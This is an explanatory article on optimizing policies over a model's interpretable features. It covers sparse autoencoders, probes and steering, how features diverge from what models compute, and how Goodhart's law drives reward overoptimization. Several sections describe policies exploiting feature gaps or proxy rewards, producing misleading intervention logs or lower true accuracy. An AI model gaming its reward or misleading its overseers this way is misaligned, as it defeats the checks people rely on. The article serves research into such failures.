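# Risks of optimizing policies over a model's interpretable features

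## What does it mean to optimize over a model's features?

Interpretability research tries to describe what happens inside a trained neural network in terms people can understand. Much of this work identifies *features*, which are internal quantities that researchers have matched to concepts such as a landmark, a programming error or a refusal to answer. At first, researchers mostly inspected features and adjusted a few by hand. They have since begun to apply optimizers to them, which are automatic procedures that search for whatever raises a numerical score. An optimizer might choose which of a language model's features to amplify at each word, or its score might depend on whether a feature takes a certain value.

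Control through named features leaves a record that people can read, and reading a feature that tracks factual accuracy costs far less than using a fact-checker. But both uses depend on the features meaning what people think they mean. A *feature gap* is any difference between what people think a feature means and what the model computes with it. Optimization may lead a policy to exploit feature gaps that raise its score.

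### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a long vector of numbers, the *activation*, for each token. A single entry of that vector rarely means anything alone. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a study of a robot-control network, gives the usual reason, which is that the network represents far more quantities than a layer's activation has entries. Each entry therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several entries.

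In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked from the hypothesis that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that people interpret as representing a concept. Two directions that are not quite perpendicular overlap, so moving the activations along one also moves them partly along the other.

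To find the directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes one value per feature:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The resulting list $f$ is the *code*, and it usually has many more entries than $x$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

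$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes the *reconstruction error* $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the features leave out. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature values, which drives most of them to zero. A higher $\lambda$ gives shorter codes, which are easier to read, but a worse reconstruction. Some variants enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest values, but they make the same trade-off. The loss doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful or what later layers of the model do with $x$.

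Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features failed to capture up to 35% of it.

The last step is to name each feature. A person or, more often now, a language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a short *feature label*. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" because its highest values fell almost entirely on references to the bridge. Its lower values also fell on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions, so the label describes the feature's high values better than its lower ones.

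### Reading and writing

A *probe* works in the opposite order from an SAE. The researcher starts with a concept and labeled examples, then trains a small classifier to detect the concept in activations. The simplest kind computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $w$ is a learned direction and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1 that people can treat as a probability. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, since each row of the encoder matrix also computes one quantity from the activation.

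*Steering* is the writing counterpart. While the model runs, a program replaces the activation at some layer with

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. As *Qwen-Scope* (2026) puts the convention, positive values of the strength $\alpha$ amplify the feature with direction $d$ and negative values suppress it. Another version fixes a feature at a large value throughout, which the robot study uses to test whether the network acts on the feature at all.

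That test is needed because a direction that accurately predicts a model's behavior may not change that behavior when used for steering. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a probe to predict whether a small language model's answer to an arithmetic puzzle would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the probe ranked the correct one higher about 98% of the time. Yet steering along the probe's direction changed accuracy no more than steering along a random direction did. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) similarly describes two features whose top examples both suggested "green" but which had different effects. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to a question about the color of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other had no effect on that answer, but it did change the answer to a question about green's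 hexadecimal color code.

Steering that does work tends to move more than its target. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four language models. For each feature Duan measured whether the effect on the output pointed the same way across contexts, and how many features in a later layer moved along with it. For a small push, a later feature $j$ with value $\phi_j(x)$ changes by roughly

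$$\Delta \phi_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(x) \cdot d$$

so it moves whenever the steered direction $d$ overlaps with the direction to which feature $j$ is sensitive. Duan found that cheap statistics could partly forecast the side effects before any steering, but the best predictor differed from model to model. How crowded a feature's neighborhood was mattered most in GPT-2-small; in Pythia-70M, side effects depended mainly on how directly the feature acted on the output tokens.

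Crowding can make a feature look stronger than it is. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest $\alpha$ that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, and found that features with many near neighbors tended to need a smaller $\alpha$ (the strongest rank correlation was −0.55). They suggest that steering such a feature also activates neighbors that promote the same behavior. They did not measure unwanted effects, so this remains an interpretation of a moderate correlation, though the geometry behind it is simple. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that few features affect the output along one stable direction, and that most of the structured effects spanned several directions.

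### A worked example with two features

Take a network whose activations have only two entries, and an SAE with two features whose directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their overlap, the dot product $d_1 \cdot d_2$, is 0.6. (Real dictionaries hold thousands of features, mostly with smaller overlaps.) Suppose the activation is $x = (3, 1)$, the code is $(2, 1)$ and the decoder's constant is zero. Then

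$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$$

and the reconstruction error is $(0.4, 0.2)$.

The code $(2.25, 1.25)$ reconstructs $x$ exactly, but with $\lambda = 0.8$ its loss is $0.8 \times 3.5 = 2.8$. The code $(2, 1)$ has the lowest possible loss, 2.6, which is the sum of 0.2 for the reconstruction error and $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ for the feature values. The error therefore comes from the penalty on feature values, not from poor training.

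Now a program raises feature 2 by 2. The activation becomes

$$x' = (3, 1) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)$$

and the log of the intervention contains one entry: feature 2, plus 2. Yet the reading along $d_1$, the dot product of the activation with $d_1$, has gone from 3 to 4.2. It rose by $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, which is the rule Khan and colleagues give: steering by $\alpha$ shifts a direction with overlap $c$ by about $\alpha c$. A later layer that responds to $d_1$ now receives a considerably stronger signal, although nobody touched feature 1.

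Running the SAE again would not necessarily reveal this. An encoder with rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ and both biases at $-0.25$ produces the code $(2, 1)$ for the original activation and $(2, 3)$ for the steered one. Feature 1 has the same value in both codes because this encoder subtracts the overlap. The later layers may or may not do the same. Whether feature 1 "really" changed depends on how the network uses its activations, which SAE training did not test.

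### Three ways to connect an optimizer

The optimizers mostly use *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by scoring the results of what it tries. At each step the system is in some *state* and takes an *action*. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that picks an action in each state, and a *reward* is a number that grades the result. Training makes actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected. In the usual setup for a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward scores the finished response. Some rewards check directly for what people want, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution. Others are *proxies*, measurable quantities used in place of what people want. Optimizing a proxy can lead to *overoptimization*, where training pushes the proxy so far that the result people want stops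 improving or gets worse.

**Features as actions.** The policy chooses which of a model's features to amplify or suppress. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) keeps the language model and its SAE fixed and trains only a small policy network, along with a second network that estimates expected reward. The policy receives the activation at one layer and picks one of roughly 16,000 features. A program then adds that feature's direction to the activation at a preset strength, the model produces a token, and the cycle repeats. On math problems, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The method produces a log with one named feature per token, which Cho and colleagues value more than the modest gains in accuracy. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that amplifies some features and suppresses others,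 adjusting an average of 58 at once in the larger of the paper's two models.

If the outcome reward is sound, the policy here can score only by getting answers right, so exploiting a feature gap does not make the answers wrong. It can, however, make the log misleading. Suppose that in the two-feature example the answer improved because of the extra 1.2 along $d_1$. The log would attribute the improvement to feature 2, and a person reading it would misunderstand why the model succeeded. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that features that mix several meanings may lead the policy to select proxies and that automatic labels are noisy. Better labels would not fix another weakness. Their policy receives the whole activation, including the reconstruction error, so it may pick a feature in response to something that no feature represents.

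Without a sound reward, optimizing over features can also harm performance on the task. Ferrao and colleagues trained their policy on a proxy, a dataset recording which responses raters preferred. Their larger model fitted those preferences better than a conventionally fine-tuned version of the same model, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 75.73% to zero. They suspect that the features useful for pleasing raters are entangled with those needed for math.

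When features serve as the reward, the policy acts in text or movement and a feature or probe grades what it does. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce false claims by a language model. Probes flag a doubtful claim, the policy chooses to keep, retract or correct it and writes a response, and further probes estimate whether the response resolved the problem. These probes imitate a larger model with web search, at about a ninetieth of the cost per graded response. During training they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can raise its score only by changing the text, not just by altering its own activations. *SAEPO* (2026) gives features a smaller role, using a frozen SAE to assign credit to each token.

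An exploit does more damage here because the feature defines success. Suppose the reward is the reading along $d_1$ in the example. Text that raises feature 2 by one unit earns 0.6 even if it contains no more of the concept that $d_1$ stands for, and the policy can keep earning reward this way unless some other check stops it. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used their almost perfect correctness probe as the reward, accuracy dropped by 25 percentage points. In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a selector that picked candidate movements with much higher SAE-based reward than random ones. The robot policy succeeded in one of four simulated trials with the selector and in all four without it. Four trials are too few to show how large the effect is, but the selector also did no better than picking movements at random.

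A **latent action** is a learned code that a policy outputs and a decoder turns into text or movement. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a choice among some 152,000 tokens with a choice among 128 codes. It trains one network to assign a code to each step using the next token, and another to rebuild that token from the code and the preceding context. A policy then learns to predict the code without seeing the next token, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy while the text-producing network stays frozen. For robots, *ELA* (2026) similarly infers a code from how the scene changes between two moments, and a decoder converts the code into motor commands.

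Nobody labels these codes, and the method works whether or not a person could. This avoids the harm of a misleading record, at least until someone names the codes and treats the names as explanations. The method's weak point is the decoder, which learned from codes inferred from recorded text or video. A policy optimized for reward may pair codes with situations in ways that are *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in that data, and the decoder's output can then be poor. A sound outcome reward penalizes the policy for such output, but a proxy may not. Latent actions also have an initial advantage over SAE features for control, because their training ties each code to what happens next, while an SAE learns only to reconstruct the activation it was given.

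## Where do features differ from what the model computes?

Features can differ from what the model computes in several ways. An SAE may omit part of an activation, and a feature may cover more or less than its label suggests. A feature may also detect a concept that later layers ignore, or reflect the data run through the network more than what the network learned. A reconstruction may look accurate but still disrupt the model's behavior when used in place of the original activation. Researchers have measured all of these gaps, but mostly without an optimizer, so they measured the gaps that exist before any policy exploits them.

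### What the dictionary leaves out

Feature values don't show what the reconstruction error contains. Part of the error comes from concepts too rare to get a feature, and a bigger dictionary reduces that part. Templeton and colleagues found that how often a concept occurs largely predicts whether an SAE has a feature for it. But the error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, so rare concepts don't account for all of it.

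Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what remains. They took SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open language models from Google and Meta, and fitted the best linear map $B$ from each activation to its reconstruction error. This splits the activation into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + e$$

Here $Bx$ is the linear error and $e$ is the nonlinear error. The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, wider dictionaries had less linear error than narrow ones but about as much nonlinear error. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly as dictionaries got wider. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part contains concepts the SAE has not yet learned a feature for, and that SAEs of any width may be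 unable to learn the nonlinear part.

The evidence for that inference is fairly thin. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. There is firmer evidence that the model uses both parts of the error. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size.

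SAE reconstruction errors hurt a model's predictions, but not unusually so for their size. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction hurt predictions more than a random change of the same size. Follow-up work, which Engels and colleagues summarize, found that this excess disappears when the comparison is a change toward another real activation instead of one in a random direction.

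One reason a standard SAE might miss something is that it can only add features together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the example of "Starbucks", which means more than "star" plus "coffee". Their decoder also includes products of feature values:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, d_{ij} + \dots$$

The direction $d_{ij}$ contributes only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active, and a further term does the same for triples. Across four language models, classifiers using PolySAE features scored about 8% better on average than those using ordinary SAE features. The reconstruction error stayed about the same, so PolySAE gives better features without shrinking the part of the activation they omit. It also complicates control, because the effect of raising feature $i$ depends on which other features are active. A log entry such as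 "feature 2, plus 2" therefore no longer corresponds to one fixed change in the activation.

### Features that cover less or more than their labels

The sparsity penalty can make a feature miss some instances of its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that this happens when one concept implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it also starts with S. Suppose the network represents these two concepts with perpendicular directions $u_S$ and $u_{\text{short}}$, each of length 1, so that the activation for "short" is $u_S + u_{\text{short}}$. If a dictionary has one feature for each direction, both features must have a value of 1 to reconstruct this activation, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.

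If we replace the second feature's direction with $(u_S + u_{\text{short}})/\sqrt{2}$, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation, at a value of $\sqrt{2}$, and the sparsity penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct "short" perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. In that dictionary, the "starts with S" feature is zero on "short" but works normally on other S words. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

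Researchers reproduced this effect, called feature absorption, with synthetic data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a narrower feature occurred only alongside a broader one, the SAE's latent for the broader feature did not activate whenever the narrower feature was present.

Chanin and colleagues then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines how many of a detector's hits are right with how many true cases it catches, and 1 is perfect). It was active on most S words but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the main feature, but its value was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount along that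 direction. To check that the model relied on this contribution, they removed the S component from the "short" feature. Switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of SAEs that were tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The obvious remedy for omission, a bigger dictionary, therefore tends to make absorption worse. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, which counted only cases where the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature clearly replaced it. A person who labels the S feature from its top examples will see only words starting with S, and won't see the S words that the feature misses.

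Features can also cover more than their labels suggest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a robot-control model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They gave the label "transport" to a feature that was active while the robot carried an object. The feature's value also rose as the arm approached the object's destination. When they amplified it in three simulated tasks, the robot skipped the grasp and moved straight to the destination, once colliding with the basket it was supposed to fill. They had already noticed the link with the destination, so they count this result as support for their interpretation. But someone who knew only the label and amplified the feature to make the robot carry objects more reliably would have stopped it from picking them up.

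### Features that track a concept without driving behavior

A feature can fit its label well and still be useless for steering, as the correctness probe was. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a way to tell in advance. They first multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction would most promote if no later layer intervened. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and take the best-ranked token on the list. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the output score is the increase in

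$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero. Moderate steering had no recognizable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in a late layer, promoted "hair". Its input score was zero and its output score was 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

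Few features in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Features in the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs, scored low on both. These features might still affect the output in ways that a list of promoted tokens does not capture.

Promoting a word is also easier than changing a behavior. Khan and colleagues discarded features that barely affected the output, then searched for the strength at which each remaining feature would work. In one 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not reach the target at any strength tested. This may be because the kind of answer is largely determined by layer 36, so a feature there can only influence the wording.

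Researchers have disputed how well SAEs steer compared with simpler methods since *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. A language model gives each steered response three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one gives zero overall. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, steered at two layers. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method, and DiffMean steers with the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept.

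| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 | *AxBench* |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | *AxBench* |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 | *AxBench* |
| SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 | *AxBench* |
| SAE features, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 | Arad and colleagues |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 | Arad and colleagues |

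Arad and colleagues describe the improvement from filtering features as two- to threefold, which is about right relative to the original SAE scores. Relative to their own unfiltered features, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31, so something else in their setup accounts for much of the improvement over the original scores. Even the filtered features scored about half as well as asking the model for the concept.

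The more recent *Steering LLMs?*, a self-described partial rebuttal of *AxBench*, reports SAE scores close to those of LoRA, a fine-tuning method, when labeled examples guide both the choice and the naming of features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests that choosing features is hard partly because a concept is often split among several of them, and those most strongly correlated with a behavior are not necessarily the best for steering it. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, so adding some of them may help. Both approaches require knowing the target concept in advance, so they lose some of the appeal of a dictionary that finds concepts by itself.

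In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that more interpretable SAEs tended to be better for steering, but the link was weak. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score measured how well a language model could describe features from examples and then predict which new passages would activate them. The steering score came from the *AxBench* procedure. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.298 between the two scores. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent among the densest.

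Wang and colleagues then kept only features that, when amplified, greatly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, a test that ignores labels. This at least doubled the average steering score on every model. On Gemma 2 2B, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 using Arad and colleagues' output score. However, Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which probably inflates the improvement. Among the selected features, the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that once someone has picked out the features that steer, an SAE with clearer labels is no better for control than one with vaguer labels. Because the study ranks whole SAEs, it doesn't establish that well-labeled features within one SAE steer badly.

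Robot models have the same problem. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran more than 394,000 simulated episodes with six of them. From a late layer of π0.5, a classifier could tell with 99.3% accuracy what kind of instruction the robot had received, such as a correct one, an empty one or a negated one. Yet over 3,396 episodes the kind of instruction made no significant difference to what the robot did. (On one group of tasks this experiment gives 80% success with an empty instruction, while another table in the paper gives 0%, so the behavioral result deserves some caution.)

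Their attempts to remove features also show that a test of causation can easily mislead. Zeroing the features for "put" initially cut success from 100% to 5%, but the intervention had also disrupted the connections that carry information past the layer. After they corrected for this, removing two to five features for a concept had no significant effect, probably because the model stores the same information in several places. Amplifying features did reduce success, by 14% at seven times a feature's natural value and by about half at fifteen times.

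### Accurate reconstructions that break the model

The usual measure of a reconstruction is the share of variance that it explains:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. This weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose one direction has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, and the next layer uses only the second. An SAE that reproduces the first perfectly and ignores the second explains 99% of the variance while deleting everything that the next layer needs.

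Grant and colleagues tested SAE reconstructions in π0.5, a robot model that plans 50 movements at a time and has a separate activation for each. One way to save compute is to average the 50 activations, reconstruct the average and apply the same correction at every position. These reconstructions explained 95 to 98% of the variance, but inserting them into the running model cut its success rate from 96% to 8%. With a separate reconstruction for each position, the success rate was 94%. The early positions set the initial direction of the movement and the late ones make fine adjustments, so averaging removes differences that the robot needs.

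A larger test with 2,500 episodes per condition gave success rates of 74.5% for the unmodified model, 0.4% with averaging and 69.9% with separate reconstructions. The model with separate reconstructions succeeded about as often overall as the original but behaved differently. Its success rate fell from 79% to 41% on one of the ten tasks and rose from 60% to 99% on another.

In X-VLA, a smaller robot model, averaged reconstructions worked slightly better than separate ones, so averaging isn't always the cause of failure. In OpenVLA, a model that picks each component of a movement from 256 fixed steps, SAEs explained 87 to 96% of the variance, yet success was zero at every layer but the last. A small reconstruction error can change the choice to a neighboring step, and that mistake carries over into the next choice. A version of the model that outputs continuous numbers kept 99.2% success with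 SAEs inserted. How much reconstruction error a model can tolerate therefore depends on how its later layers use the activation, which explained variance doesn't measure.

### Features that reflect the data

A sensible label or a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature belongs to a computation the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison applied SAEs to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and found that the metrics did not separate trained networks from ones with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any meaning in its features must come from the text and the architecture. Each token enters the network as its own vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without erasing which token was there, so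 an SAE can still find a feature for a particular word.

A related problem in robot models is that a feature may be real but tied to a few training examples. Swann and colleagues sorted features into general ones, which respond to an event such as a grasp across many scenes, and memorized ones, which stay active through much of one episode or a few similar ones. They labeled 15 features of each kind by hand for each dataset and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest. For π0.5, it classified 97% of features as memorized after training on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 89% after training on DROID, a more varied collection of real-world recordings. For OpenVLA, it classified 99.6% as memorized.

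Thirty labels are few for sorting thousands of features, and Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some general features are misclassified because the events they respond to are rare in the data. They put more weight on the comparison between datasets and conclude that the robot model itself memorizes. In support, they trained seven SAEs from different random starting points and found much the same leading features in each, so those features are unlikely to be an accident of SAE training. But all seven SAEs used the same recorded activations, so a feature that arose only from the narrow choice of episodes would also have appeared in all seven.

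For control, the distinction between general and memorized features matters more than the exact percentages. Amplifying a general feature for lining up the gripper made the robot hover above the object in three different tasks, consistent with the feature's label. Amplifying memorized features sometimes pushed the arm in a fixed direction and sometimes seemed to replay a memorized movement. Many features with a clear meaning still had weak or unpredictable effects.

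These SAEs also used activations averaged over positions. Grant and colleagues found this averaging very destructive in the same model, though mainly in a different part of it. Swann and colleagues avoided that damage by adding a feature's direction to the original activations instead of replacing them, but their dictionaries still can't represent anything the averaging removed.

### What a feature description would have to get right

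When people use a feature for control, they rely on a prediction: if a program changes this feature, the model's behavior will change in that way. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a formal standard for such predictions called *causal abstraction*. It compares the network $N$ with a simpler model $H$ whose variables are the named features, using a translation $T$ from the network's internal state to the values of those variables. For an input $s$ and an intervention $i$, there are two ways to get an answer. One is to intervene in the network, let it run and translate the result. The other is to translate first and make the corresponding change in the simple model. $H$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if both give the same answer,

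$$T(N_i(s)) = H_i(T(s))$$

for every input and intervention in a stated set. The absorbed S feature fails this test. If a program sets "starts with S" to zero, the simple model predicts that the network will no longer know the first letter of "short". In fact nothing changes, because the feature was already at zero and the information came from elsewhere.

Nobody can check every input and intervention, so researchers sample some and report the average error. Some samples are tiny. Arad and colleagues' output score, for example, uses one prompt and one strength. But even a large sample supports only a limited conclusion. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error on pairs of inputs and interventions drawn from the test distribution, and suppose that a policy makes no pair more than $k$ times as common as it was in the test. Then

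$$\text{average error under the policy} \le k\,\varepsilon$$

If the description fails completely on one pair in 1,000 and is exact on the rest, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. A policy that makes the failing pairs 1,000 times as common would encounter only failing pairs, and even a perfect measurement of $\varepsilon$ would not have ruled this out. If the policy reaches pairs that the test could never have produced, there is no finite $k$ and the test gives no guarantee.

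Policies can easily reach such pairs. A dictionary of 16,000 features contains about 128 million pairs, and a test that changes one feature at a time covers none of them. Ferrao and colleagues' policy adjusted 58 features at once. Features can also fit worse when the inputs change. When Grant and colleagues applied SAEs to X-VLA, reconstructing each position separately explained 99.2% of the variance on LIBERO but only 36% on tasks with a different simulated robot. They attribute the drop to features that do not fully transfer. If a policy finds reward in unfamiliar states, the features could fit just as badly there.

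## Why would an optimizer find those differences?

An optimizer can exploit a feature gap without information about where it is. It tries many things and repeats whatever scored well, whether the score came from real quality or from an error. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Researchers call this *Goodhart's law*, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes it to several mechanisms. Some only make the score overestimate quality, while others make the result worse than it would be without optimization.

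### Choosing the best-looking option

Suppose a program uses a feature to score 1,000 candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Each response's score is $S = V + E$, where $V$ is its true value and $E$ is the feature's error. Suppose also that $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the feature is right on average.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers averages about 3.24, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The scores, $V + E$, have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best score averages $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.58$. Since $V$ and $E$ vary equally, each contributes half of that average, so the chosen response is worth about 2.29 and the other 2.29 is error.

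Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables. When both means are zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}\; s$$

If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the best score would average about 10.3, and only a tenth of that would be true value.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The same applies to picking features. If 16,000 features had no effect and each measured effect were standard normal noise, the best one would still appear, on average, to have an effect of almost 4 standard deviations.

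Although its score overstates its value, the chosen response is still worth 2.29 more than an average one, and more search improves it further. With a million candidates, the top-scoring response would score about 6.9 and have a true value of about 3.4. If independent normal errors were the only problem, optimizing harder would keep increasing the true value, but by less than the score suggests.

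In practice it can stop helping. Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of human raters. They used its judgments on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and test smaller reward models, then optimized a language model against those proxies. One method was *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each method moved the policy $\pi$ from the original $\pi_0$, they used the KL divergence

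$$K = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This is zero if the two policies give every response $y$ the same probability. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000.

As $K$ grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed

$$G = a\sqrt{K} - bK$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. More training data for the proxy gave better results and less overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

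Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under the rule above a higher score always means a higher expected value. The errors must have a different distribution, depend on the true value, or change as the policy moves.

### Why rare, extreme errors are worse

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed how much the result of optimization depends on the largest errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$ as $t$ grows. For example, an error that exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1 is heavy-tailed, while a normally distributed error is light-tailed.

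With that heavy-tailed error in the example with 1,000 responses, the winner's score averages about 14, but its true value averages only about 0.4, compared with 2.29 before. Almost every winner wins because of one enormous error, so the score is a poor measure of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives an expected true value no better than average. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

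The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is to limit $K$, which keeps the policy close to the original model. For normal errors this works. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an inequality that, applied to a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, gives for every $t > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[E] \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

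The best choice of $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[E] \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A policy that stays close to the original therefore can't have a large average error.

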